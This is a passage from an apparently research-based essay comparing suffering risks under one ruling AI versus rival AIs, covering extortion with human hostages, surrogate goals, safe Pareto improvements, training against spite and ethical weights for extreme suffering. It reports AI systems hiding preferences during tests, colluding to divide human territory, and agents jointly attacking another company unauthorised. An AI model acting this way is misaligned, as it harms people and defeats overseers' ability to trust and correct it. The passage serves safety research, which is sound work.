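| Digital workers | Their treatment depends on one system, which can afford to spare them | Sparing them may mean falling behind | Rivals, if any system cares; otherwise unclear |
| Simulations | The system studies people, evolution and possible aliens | The systems also study one another | Rivals, slightly |
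| Near misses | One mistake may affect everything | A mistake is more likely, but each covers less | Unclear |
| Cruel or vengeful goals | Nobody can restrain the ruler | Others may restrain a cruel system, or provoke it | Unclear |
| Executed threats | Little danger, except from earlier commitments | A danger while some actor cares about the victims | Rivals |
| Struggle for control | May end quickly | May continue or recur | Rivals, in most cases |
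| Duration | May last as long as the ruler | May end in a settlement or a victory | Single order |

Sotala and Gloor discuss competition as a source of suffering in its own right. Suppose that two AI systems start at the same size. One uses workers who suffer and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spares its workers and grows by 8 per cent. After fifty years, the first is about two and a half times as large as the second. The kinder system may have to abandon its policy or lose. Under a single order, it could keep the policy because it would have no competitors.

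Competition produces misery only if unhappy minds are more productive. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy minds might work best, and contrast it with Hanson's forecast that digital copies of human brains would spend most of their time working but would generally be happy. They observe that Hanson's forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

Near misses and cruelty are harder to compare because the number of systems has two opposite effects. If each system has an independent 1 per cent chance of cruel goals, so does a sole ruler, whose cruelty would extend everywhere. With ten equal rivals, the chance that at least one is cruel rises to about 9.6 per cent, but each controls only a tenth of the world. The expected share of the world under cruel control is 1 per cent in both cases.

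The two worlds are therefore equally bad on average if harm is proportional to territory. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding a wholly terrible future should prefer the rivals, since all ten would have to be cruel to produce one, while someone who wants no one to live under a cruel ruler should prefer the single order. The example leaves out interactions among the rivals, such as one rescuing another's victims, and assumes that their goals are unrelated. If all ten came from the same developer and shared a flaw, they would offer much less protection.

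Rivals might also add happiness to the world, which an indifferent ruler would have no reason to do. Sotala and Gloor describe an argument by Shulman about civilisations that use some of their resources to create as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible. If the two take equal resources to produce, even a weak tendency towards benevolence would make pleasure outweigh suffering. A future with more suffering than happiness would then be unlikely unless a sole ruler without compassion stopped anyone from creating such pleasure. But Sotala and Gloor add that someone might create extreme suffering to extort those who want to prevent it, which is a danger mainly where there are several powers.

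The worst case among rival AIs should be compared with the worst case under a single order. People often compare it with the typical case instead, imagining hostages in torment among the rivals and a quick death for everyone under the single order. Suppose, for illustration, that an outcome worth −100 has a 5 per cent chance among rivals and a 3 per cent chance under a single order. The expected loss is 5 among rivals and 3 under the single order, so only the difference of 2 counts against rivalry. Someone who assumed that the outcome could not happen under a single order would count the whole 5 against rivalry.

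Even a correct comparison of probabilities can rank conflict and a stable order wrongly if it ignores how long each lasts. A conflict that causes 100 units of suffering a year for 50 years causes 5,000 units in total. A stable order that causes 10 units a year reaches that total after 500 years, and the total keeps growing for as long as the order lasts.

### Published probability estimates

Few people have put numbers on these risks, and the published judgements disagree. Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. They base this on descriptions of how such suffering could arise, without calculating a probability for each. DiGiovanni judges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, also without giving a number.

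The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Sotala and Gloor include futures in which only a small fraction of an enormous population suffers, while DiGiovanni is writing about the worst cases. Sotala and Gloor's broader category could be about as likely as extinction even if the worst cases were far less likely.

One author on an online forum estimates that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as several AI systems becoming extremely powerful at around the same time, but calls this a wild guess. The author worries less about a single system because a conflict needs at least two sides and humans would be too weak to be one of them. This reasoning covers only conflict, not digital workers, simulations or near misses, so it cannot show that rivalry is worse overall.

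Guesses about reversed goals are just as rough. In another online discussion, one participant lowered an estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000, while another put one version of the accident below 1 in a million. They disagreed mainly about whether developers would notice the error in time.

*My beliefs, updated*, a list of personal probabilities on Pablo Stafforini's website, gives a 60 per cent chance that a single authority will eventually control Earth and a 5 per cent chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. Another writer gave 72 and 52 per cent for nearly the same propositions. Human control might not reduce suffering because, as DiGiovanni notes, a system with human values might be especially inclined to spread sentient life without preventing serious suffering in it. Neither list compares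 a misaligned ruler with misaligned rivals, since a single authority could also be a human world government.

No published estimate appears to make that comparison directly. Nobody has the information for a reliable one, because there are no past cases to count and no one knows what a future system would want or whether its digital workers could suffer. Even moderate uncertainty about each step produces a very wide range. Suppose there is a 10 to 90 per cent chance that digital workers can suffer and, if they can, a 1 to 50 per cent chance that a sole ruler would create vast numbers of them and let them suffer. The combined probability is then between 0.1 and 45 per cent. Two people could compare their estimates only if they also agreed on how much suffering makes a future worse than extinction.

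### Rankings that do not need exact figures

Some comparisons are still defensible without probabilities:

- **Lasting torment is less likely than death for humans in either world.** Many goals give an AI system a reason to kill people or let them die, and few give it a reason to keep them alive in pain.
- **Executed threats are more likely among rivals than under an established single order.** A sole ruler has no rival to threaten.
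- **A sole ruler can do more harm than any one of several equal rivals.** It controls more, and nobody can stop it.
- **A single order is more likely to keep humans in misery if its goals refer to people than if they do not.** An indifferent system has little reason to keep anyone alive.

These rankings do not settle which world has the worse downside tail, because that depends on whether digital minds can suffer and how close misaligned systems will come to human values. Reasonable people disagree about both.

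Suppose someone doubts that digital minds can suffer and expects most AI systems to be indifferent to people. On this view, a single ruling AI would probably be indifferent too, so its worst cases would add little danger beyond extinction. But if even one of ten rival AIs cared about people, the others could threaten it with human suffering, so nearly all the danger from threats counts against rivalry. Someone who expects near misses, or vast numbers of suffering digital workers, should count much more danger against the single order and may conclude that it has the worse tail.

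## What could prevent the worst cases while AI systems remain rivals

An AI system that cares about people gives its rivals a reason to threaten them, but it is also those people's best hope of recovery. A good safeguard would let the system keep caring about people without giving anyone a reason to hurt them.

### A harmless target for threats

One candidate is the surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that designers add to an AI system to attract threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere unless she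 pays. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive.

The same trick could apply to system A, which holds ten million people hostage and demands half of system B's data centres. Suppose B's designers have made it dread the sphere as much as the torment of the hostages. As in the earlier calculation, A gains 10 if B gives in, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and loses 1 if it carries out either threat. Tormenting the hostages would cause 100 units of suffering.

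| | A threatens the people | A threatens to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| A's average gain | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 |
| B's average loss of resources | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Average human suffering | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0 |

B still loses resources to extortion, and A may grow stronger on them. But when B refuses, nobody gets hurt.

This works only if A expects B to give in as often as before. If B gave in to the sphere threat just 10 per cent of the time, that threat would be worth 0.1 to A, and A would go back to threatening people. If B gave in 30 per cent of the time, the sphere threat would be worth 2.3, making B a more attractive victim. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to leave threats about as profitable as they were. He also worries that if the goal made threats less profitable, extortionists would have a reason to punish whoever adopted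 it, and would aim the punishment at what the adopter originally cared about.

When the two threats are equal, A has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk's work, suggests giving A a small incentive to choose it. B could respond to a sphere threat that takes A 1 unit of resources to carry out as it would to a threat to people that takes 1.01 units. A then has the same chance that B gives in while using slightly fewer resources, and this saving also compensates A for the risk that B is only pretending to have the new goal.

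Setting these terms is difficult because B may not know A's costs. Suppose other systems would punish A for hurting people, which raises the cost of that threat to 6, but would not punish it over spheres. The threat to people is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8, so A would never have made it. The sphere threat is still worth 1.2, so B's surrogate goal has led to extortion that would not otherwise have happened. B could respond by giving in to sphere threats less often, if it knew how much the punishment worried A. Baumann (2019) models this uncertainty in *Surrogate goals and private information*, and in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* he names private information as one of two key obstacles. He still thinks surrogate goals might be among the most promising ways to reduce the harm from threats.

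The method can fail in other ways. A might threaten the people and the sphere together to increase the pressure, so Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, which would let A raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead. If ten systems care about people, they would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, because hurting people puts pressure on all ten and a sphere that only B dreads does not. B might also waste resources on preventing harmless spheres, or try to delete the surrogate goal because it makes B vulnerable.

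B's developers can install a surrogate goal without A's agreement, as long as A can check that it is real. If A doubts it, A threatens people as before, which is no worse than having no surrogate goal. The method can work even if A is thoroughly misaligned, because it relies only on A preferring a threat that takes fewer resources and works equally well. B can be misaligned in other respects too, provided that its developers installed the goal while they still controlled its training. But the method is useless if A wants people to suffer for its own sake. The clearest sign of failure would be that rivals know about the surrogate goal and still threaten people. Developers could get an earlier warning from tests in which B gives in to threats against people and threats against the surrogate goal at different rates.

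### First tests in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran such tests in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory by threatening either to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant or to burn its own money. The surrogate goal was to treat the threat to burn money like the ordinary threat.

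The simplest method, explaining the idea in the prompt, worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) brought the model's responses to the two threats much closer together. A three-step method did almost as well. One copy of the model detected a threat to burn money, another rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and a third decided whether to give in without seeing the original.

The researchers also tested whether burning money had begun to affect the models' choices in general, using 1,216 situations that involved no such threat. The three-step method shifted the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, and fine-tuning shifted them by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt shifted them by a little over 5 per cent if the model could reason in writing first and by more than 10 per cent if it could not.

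These results are encouraging about one narrow requirement, but the models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. Before the researchers adjusted the prompts, some models seemed never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experiment also had no threatener free to choose its target, so it could not test whether one would switch its threats from rumours to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents could extract with each kind of threat.

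The three-step method also depends on keeping the copy of the model that makes the decision from knowing that the threat is harmless to the user. The researchers worried that a copy that knew this might be less willing to give in. A powerful system would probably know, so for the method to work, it would have to dread the sphere while understanding that humans do not.

### The same demands with a less harmful conflict

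Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who hand a game over to representatives, such as AI systems, without knowing how they will play it. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome when the representatives play a game Γ, and *u* for the players' payoffs. A changed game Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

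*u*(Π(Γ′)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ))

for every player with certainty. The players need not estimate how likely any outcome is.

In their example, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or hold back. If both demand it, their armies fight. The representatives could leave the armies at home, but neither would do so unilaterally, because an armed country would invade an unarmed one.

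The two countries can change their instructions together. Each tells its representative to raise no army and to treat a clash between the two unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war. The instructions take effect only if both countries give them. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| Who demands the desert | Original game | Payoffs in the new instructions | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
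|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 (war) | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives see the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3, and every other result is unchanged. This reasoning assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

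In the equilibrium in which both representatives choose at random, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is 1 in 16. The original game is then worth 0.75 to each country, and the new instructions raise this to 1. If the representatives were certain to clash, each country would gain 4. The change helps in both cases, so the countries can agree to it without agreeing on how likely a clash is.

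The systems also don't have to agree on a fair way to divide the desert. Kokotajlo's two systems went to war because they defined a fair split differently. A safe Pareto improvement would let them keep their definitions and their incompatible demands, and change only what happens after the demands clash. In one version, the systems bargain as they otherwise would, but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree.

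In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if its rival refuses. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Humans might still die in the struggle, but a similar agreement that ruled out hostages would remove the part of the conflict that could be worse than extinction.

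The guarantee covers only the parties to the bargain. If system B cares about people, their suffering counts as a loss to B, so a change that increased it would have to make up for that loss by B's own standards. If neither system cares about people, a change that makes both systems better off could make people worse off. The two systems might, for instance, replace a destructive battle with a contest over which can get more work out of its human captives.

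Most of these changes need both sides to take part, although Oesterheld and Conitzer describe cases in which one side can benefit everyone by changing its own representative's instructions. The changes can work between misaligned systems, since each side only has to pursue its own interests competently. Each side also needs a way to check that the other has kept its word. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose breach anyone can detect by watching what happens, such as a promise of disarmament that rules out certain actions. Watching for a breach might be easier than inspecting an AI system's code. But if a system breaks a promise not to torture hostages, its rivals find out only after people have suffered.

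### A guarantee no worse than giving in

An AI system might refuse a change that would make everyone better off. It might expect its rival to bargain harder, or the two might prefer different improvements and be unable to agree on one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for conditions under which self-interested agents would accept such a change anyway.

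In one example, two people's AI assistants disagree over a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants do not agree, nobody meets and both people get 0. Each assistant may insist on its person's favourite slot because it thinks the other will probably yield.

Suppose each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. Each first works out what would happen if both made their usual demands. If the demands clash, each program lists the alternatives it would accept, and this list can depend on how the other program behaves. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an alternative that is on both. Otherwise the clash goes ahead.

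DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, agents always do at least as well, by their own judgment, if they use programs that guarantee each player at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no one can gain without someone else losing. In the example, that payoff is 1 for each person, which is what each would get by letting the other have their favourite slot. So no player ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely.

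Each side offers a fallback in case of a clash. The first assistant offers only fallbacks that give its rival no more than the rival would get by conceding. The rival therefore has nothing to gain by starting a clash to reach the fallback, and the first assistant gives up nothing by offering it.

Under this result, refusing A's demand could never leave B with an outcome worse, by B's own standards, than handing over the data centres. B regards the torment of ten million people as much worse than that, so A could not carry out the threat. But the result would only guarantee B an outcome no worse than full concession, which might still be terrible if A had demanded control over every human on Earth.

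The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The agents take part in this kind of game at all, and each can read the other's program exactly, including how it would have responded to different programs.
- They submit their programs at the same time.
- They know what each outcome is worth to the other side.
- They are certain that others will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for offering the fallback.
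- An agent that is indifferent between offering more alternatives and offering fewer chooses to offer more.
- They can choose from a continuous range of outcomes, and adding options that are better for everyone never leads them to pick something worse.

Rival AI systems might not meet several of these conditions, particularly early on. In his later agenda, DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument does not need simultaneous commitment, though this needs a more careful check. He also notes that rivals can exploit the published program, which offers the fallback even to a rival that bargains more aggressively because the fallback exists. Making the offer conditional would apparently fix this, but he has not yet confirmed the mathematics.

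### How early commitments could close off these options

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he is not confident enough to rely on that. His agenda is about how earlier systems, or the humans who direct them, might make it impossible for advanced systems to use these improvements.

The simplest obstacle is a hasty commitment. A system that has already bound its successor to fight for 60 per cent of a resource, whatever the other side proposes, cannot renegotiate. A sensible safety rule can also block a surrogate goal. Suppose that developers guard against misalignment by forbidding their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then wipes out humanity, no one can approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when humans cannot be consulted. He thinks this would add minimal risk, but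 a misaligned system would have a reason to claim that the exception applied.

A system can also spoil the incentives for its rivals. If Alice knew that a clash between the unarmed leaders was really worth 1 to each country, she would always demand the desert. People who have insurance sometimes take more risks for a similar reason. Rivals may refuse to take part if they expect the arrangement to raise demands, so they will want some assurance that it hasn't.

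DiGiovanni describes two possible standards for this. Under the first, a system demands the same amount whether or not its rival takes part. Under the second, it demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the rival would not take part. A system that demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 had it known there would be no fallback, meets the first standard but not the second. It is unclear which standard rivals would insist on. If they insist on the second, developers may have to install a surrogate goal before the system makes any other bargaining commitment.

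The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models:

- endorse irreversible commitments that would rule out these methods, including when a user asks for such a commitment;
- fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable;
- misunderstand the idea, or reject it because of a mistake about the other side's incentives;
- claim that disputed questions about it have settled answers;
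- make a high-stakes decision without first looking for relevant information.

The center plans to start the tests with conversations and then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. It also wants to see whether just giving a model good material on the subject improves its behaviour. DiGiovanni expects unambiguous failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he is unsure how much the results will reveal about later systems. In his experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these concepts.

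Developers could check whether a deployed system demands more after learning that a fallback exists by comparing its offers in otherwise identical negotiations with and without a fallback.

### Training that does not reward spite

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements offer little protection against an agent that values its rival's losses. Developers would have to address spite while they still control what the system learns.

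The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 series on conflict suggests that broad features of the training environment might influence whether a system's goals include harming others or taking large risks, even if the system turns out misaligned. At some point in training, a capable system may realise that it is being trained and start behaving well only to protect goals it already has. Rewards can't do much to change its goals after that, so the influence would have to come earlier.

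Training that rewards a system for beating its opponents can teach it spite, as in the earlier example of a system that gives up 2 points to make its opponent lose 5. A developer could instead reward every system that reaches a set score on its own task. The system would then lose 2 points by sabotaging its opponent and gain nothing.

The developer does not need to know what goal the system is acquiring. Whether the goal is high scores, human approval or something stranger, rewarding systems for winning favours those that reduce their rivals' share of it. Human evolution is a rough parallel. An observer could hardly have predicted exactly what people would come to want, but might have guessed from how they competed and cooperated that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

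This is much less ambitious than controlling how a misaligned system bargains. The argument has not been decisively tested, and it addresses only one source of spite. A system could still learn cruelty from human writing, or acquire a malicious character from unrelated training, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. A system without spite could also carry out threats because doing so serves its goals.

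Every developer whose system might become powerful would have to train it against spite, because one spiteful system would be enough to cause harm. If a system repeatedly gave something up just to make another agent worse off, that would be a sign that the training had failed. Restraint in tests would be weaker evidence that the training had worked, since a system that recognised the test might hide its preferences.

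### Why obedience to humans may not prevent conflict

The 2022 series argues that intent alignment, which means making each AI system try to do what its human overseers want, is neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing the risk of conflict. Developers might hope that intent alignment would prevent conflict because an obedient system would presumably consult its overseers before starting a war.

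It may be insufficient because a system can have the right intentions and still bargain badly or misunderstand what its overseers would accept. Asking them would often prevent disaster, but not always. The series describes three kinds of failure:

- Developers commit early to designs that cannot later solve the problems of private information and credible promises.
- AI systems unintentionally corrupt the preferences of the people they consult, who then approve of conflict they would once have rejected.
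- A catastrophe leaves the overseers unable to intervene, and the systems act on a mistaken idea of what they wanted.

In the hostage example, B might wrongly believe that its overseers would rather see ten million people suffer than give up the data centres. If an attack has cut off communications, nobody can correct that belief. The series is about conflict that overseers would not have endorsed on reflection. But if overseers do want to threaten another population, obedience makes their AI systems more dangerous.

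The claim that intent alignment is unnecessary means only that some measures, such as removing rewards for spite, might prevent the worst outcomes even if developers fail to align a system. Those measures would not make the system obedient or return power to humans.

There is a reasonable case for putting off much of this research. Aligned and capable AI assistants could probably study conflict far faster than people can, so researchers might do better to concentrate on developing them. But rival systems could make irreversible commitments before the assistants finished the research, or become misaligned before the assistants were any help.

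Intent alignment depends on developers and overseers, and a misaligned system lacks it by definition. One failure to watch for is an irreversible step that a system takes without asking when it could have asked. Another is a decision that overseers approve after long discussions with the system but that independent people find shocking when given the same facts.

### When better cooperation makes things worse

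Several of these measures rely on AI systems being able to make promises that others can verify, but the same ability lets a system prove that it will carry out a threat. Suppose that A meets 100 targets and can at first credibly threaten only 5 of them. If each target gives in 20 per cent of the time, A carries out 4 threats. Now suppose that better commitment tools let A threaten all 100, and that 90 of them have working surrogate goals. A directs its threats against those 90 at something harmless, but it still threatens people to put pressure on the other 10 and carries out 8 of those threats, twice as many as before. In this example, the tools reduce the harm only if more than 95 per cent of targets have surrogate goals.

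The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants cooperative kinds of commitment to develop faster than other kinds, but the two are hard to separate. Making a commitment conditional does not always make it safe. For example, two systems could each promise to drop a demand for 60 per cent if the other had made the same demand. But each might fear that a rival that saw this condition would demand more, and so keep its own demand unconditional.

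If AI systems become good at settling their disputes, they may settle them in ways that harm humans. Two systems that trust each other could divide human territory without a fight and agree to return anyone who fled from one to the other, which would remove much of the protection that rivalry gives people. Hundreds of OpenAI agents joined in attacking Hugging Face, which nobody had authorised, and they did not need any advanced theory of bargaining to work together.

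This objection is more serious for some measures than for others. A joint successor that carries out a treaty for both systems could turn the rival-AI world into a single AI order, and humans would lose whatever they had gained from the rivalry. Safe Pareto improvements leave the systems with separate goals and incompatible demands, but they rely on inspection and binding promises that the systems could also use to form an alliance against humans. A surrogate goal in B requires A to believe one fact about B. It gives the two systems no new way to divide the world, so it is less likely to deprive humans of their chance of recovery.

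## How much extreme suffering should count against a good future

Surrogate goals and better training might make the worst outcomes of rivalry less likely, but neither is guaranteed to work. Anyone who prefers rival AI systems therefore accepts some chance of an outcome worse than extinction in exchange for some chance of recovery. To judge that exchange, they need to know the bad outcome's weight, which is the number of good futures it would take to balance it. A weight of 1 means the bad outcome is as far below extinction in value as the good future is above it, and a weight of 50 means it is 50 times as far below.

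### Amount and importance

How much extreme suffering should count against a good future depends on the amount of suffering, which is a matter of how many victims there are, how intensely they suffer and for how long. It also depends on how much a unit of suffering matters morally compared with a unit of happiness.

Suppose that in the good future a billion people live good lives for a thousand years. If a year of good life counts as 1 unit of happiness, the total is

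1 billion × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 billion units.

In the bad outcome, ten million people at a time live in torment for a thousand years. If a year of torment is 20 times as intense as a year of good life, the suffering comes to

10 million × 1,000 × 20 = 200 billion units.

Someone who gives both kinds of unit the same importance gets a weight of 0.2. Someone who thinks a unit of suffering matters ten times as much gets a weight of 2, even though they agree about everything that happens to the victims. It is easy to count the same conviction twice by choosing the figure of 20 because torment seems so urgent, then multiplying by 10 for the same reason.

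*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* makes a similar distinction for whole futures, between a person's moral exchange rate for good and bad things and the ratio of good to bad that the person expects. Someone who requires 10 units of happiness per unit of suffering will welcome a future with 20 and reject one with 5. Two people with the same moral views can therefore disagree about whether the future is worth having because they expect different ratios.

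### Classical utilitarianism

Classical utilitarians rank outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, giving a unit of each the same weight. They can point out that people accept suffering for a greater benefit in their own lives, as when they choose a painful operation to gain years of health. On this view, extinction is an enormous loss if the future would have held more happiness than suffering. The torment in the example is only a fifth as bad as the recovery is good.

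One objection is that the patient who suffers through the operation also gets the healthy years, whereas the ten million people in torment would get nothing from the happiness of a billion others.

If the value of lives simply adds up, enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Suppose a life of agony counts as −1,000 and a life just short of being worth living counts as −0.01. Ten billion lives of agony then add up to −10¹³, so more than 10¹⁵ of the slightly bad lives would be worse. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Many find it very hard to believe, but *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) reports that at least three writers on population ethics cannot see what is repugnant about it.

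### Views that give suffering extra weight

Suffering-focused ethics is an umbrella term for views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Gloor (2016) writes in *The case for suffering-focused ethics* that most of these views also value other things. Supporters often argue that preventing suffering is more urgent than increasing happiness, because a person in agony needs help now, while nobody is worse off because a contented person could have been happier.

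It is hard to justify any particular multiplier for suffering. A large one also conflicts with people's judgements about their own lives. If someone is happy 95 per cent of the time and suffers equally intensely for the other 5 per cent, any multiplier above 19 makes that life bad overall, even if the person is glad to be alive.

In 2018 Gloor used the term "downside-focused" for views that in practice recommend making bad outcomes less likely before making good ones more likely. He compared four futures: today's world continuing indefinitely, a paradise on Earth, a paradise across many galaxies, and a colonised universe full of misery. Most people would rank these in much the same order but disagree about how much better one is than the next. Upside-focused views rate the galactic paradise far above the other three, while downside-focused views rate the miserable universe far below the rest.

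Upside-focused and downside-focused views differ most clearly over a galactic paradise where 1 per cent of lives are constant misery. Upside-focused views still put it near the top. A mildly downside-focused view puts it about level with today's world, and a strongly downside-focused one puts it well below today's world.

By Gloor's rough threshold, a view is downside-focused if it gives preventing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as much weight as creating the best happiness. He cautions that such a ratio means little unless its user says what is being compared. Priorities also depend on how likely different futures are. Gloor guessed that a nearly ideal future was about 40 times less likely than colonised futures with much less happiness, and someone more hopeful could hold the same values but set different priorities.

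### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. They may have in mind Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Some citizens leave after learning of the child, and many readers sympathise with them.

Mogensen doubts that the story supports the view. Those who leave do nothing for the child, so they seem to be refusing to take part in a wrong rather than judging that the city's happiness is worth less than the child's pain. When he imagines the child in a distant country, suffering for reasons unconnected with the city, he no longer feels that the city should give up its happiness to save her. The same caution applies to hostages, because horror at what a threatener does to them is partly horror at the act, and a ranking of outcomes should count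 only how bad the hostages' lives are.

He does present a more formal argument for the view, without endorsing it. It has two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
- However many happy lives a population gains, enough of those slightly bad lives would make the whole addition a change for the worse.

He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that they don't depend on people unaffected by a change.

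1. One tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than *k* of them, then *m* tortured lives would be no worse than *m* × *k* of them, which contradicts the first premise for a large enough *m*.
2. Take any number of happy lives. By the second premise, adding them together with enough slightly bad lives is worse than adding nobody.
3. Replace the slightly bad lives with one tortured life, which is worse than all of them. Adding the happy lives and the one tortured life is then also worse than adding nobody.

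If this is right, the weight has no finite value, and extinction is better than any future with a single life that bad. Most people will take that as a reason to reject a premise. Denying that we can always rank two populations helps little, because extinction would still be no worse than a future with enough tortured lives. One could instead accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, or hold that some lives contain goods, such as autonomy or meaning, that no number of slightly bad lives outweighs. Good lives could then make up for tortured ones.

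A defender could also set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life below it. That defence is weaker in the case of threats, since a threatener may deliberately make its victims' lives as bad as it can.

If no good can outweigh one tortured life, even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a life seems to override every other consideration. But if we ignore any chance below one in a million, we could take a million independent risks of half that size, which together give about a 39 per cent chance of at least one such life.

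Even giving extreme suffering infinite weight doesn't automatically favour a single AI order, because that order might also contain tortured lives, as might a world that humans had recovered. This view compares only the risks of extreme suffering and gives no weight to the chance of recovery itself.

### Lives that never begin

The asymmetry is the view that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the second half: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The view is appealing because a miserable person has grounds to complain about having been born, while nobody exists to complain about a happy life that never began.

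Neutrality is hard to state consistently. If creating someone with a life worth 5 is exactly as good as creating nobody, and so is creating someone with a life worth 10, then the two lives seem equally good to create, which few people believe.

Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive, a toll that *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* puts at 7.6 billion premature deaths. But later generations no longer add to the value of recovery. If the billion people in the example have 50 years left on average, the value of the good future falls from 1,000 billion units to 50 billion. The suffering stays at 200 billion because the misery of people born later still counts, so the weight rises from 0.2 to 4.

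| View | Weight in the example | Is extinction a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 0.2 | Yes, if the future would hold more happiness than suffering |
| Suffering counts ten times as much | 2 | Yes, if the future would hold more than ten times as much happiness as suffering |
| Nothing outweighs the worst suffering | No finite number | Only if nobody would ever suffer that badly |
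| The asymmetry | 4 | Yes for people alive now, but not because others are never born |

Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses theorists who see another reason to regret extinction. They think humanity's existence has a value of its own, beyond the welfare of future people.

### Whether the worst states are more intense than the best

Most people find it easier to imagine unbearable pain than equally strong pleasure. Carl Shulman, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), argues that this may be an accident of evolution. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while one mating adds only a few, so natural selection favored animals for which the injury hurts more than the mating pleases. The designers of an artificial mind would not have to copy that imbalance. He therefore assumes by default that pleasure and pain take equal energy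 to produce, and uses this premise to argue that even weak benevolence would be enough for a good future.

A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states might also be easier to reach than pleasant ones. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage and that artificial minds need not have that link. Gloor adds that selection pressure was stronger against animals being able to give themselves endless pleasure than endless pain, so the rarity of bliss among humans is weak evidence that it is impossible.

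Knutsson (2017) disputes Shulman's claims about efficiency and symmetry, though he accepts that beings could exist who feel more pleasure and pain than humans do. The symmetry also fails on some theories of pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes an Epicurean view on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If so, no state is as far above painlessness as agony is below it.

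Shulman's argument is about designed minds. Human hostages have evolved nervous systems, in which agony is easy to cause and bliss is hard to sustain, so his argument is no reason to lower the figure of 20 in the example when an outcome affects only people on Earth. The argument matters much more for digital minds, but nobody yet has evidence either way about them.

Rivals might use extreme pleasure as well as extreme pain to influence a system that cares about both. Another commenter asked whether promises of pleasure might be as common as threats of pain.

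### What people say in surveys

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans about a world where some people always feel as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured, or where everyone alternates between the two. On average, participants thought it better for the world to exist only if it had at least about 75 per cent happiness.

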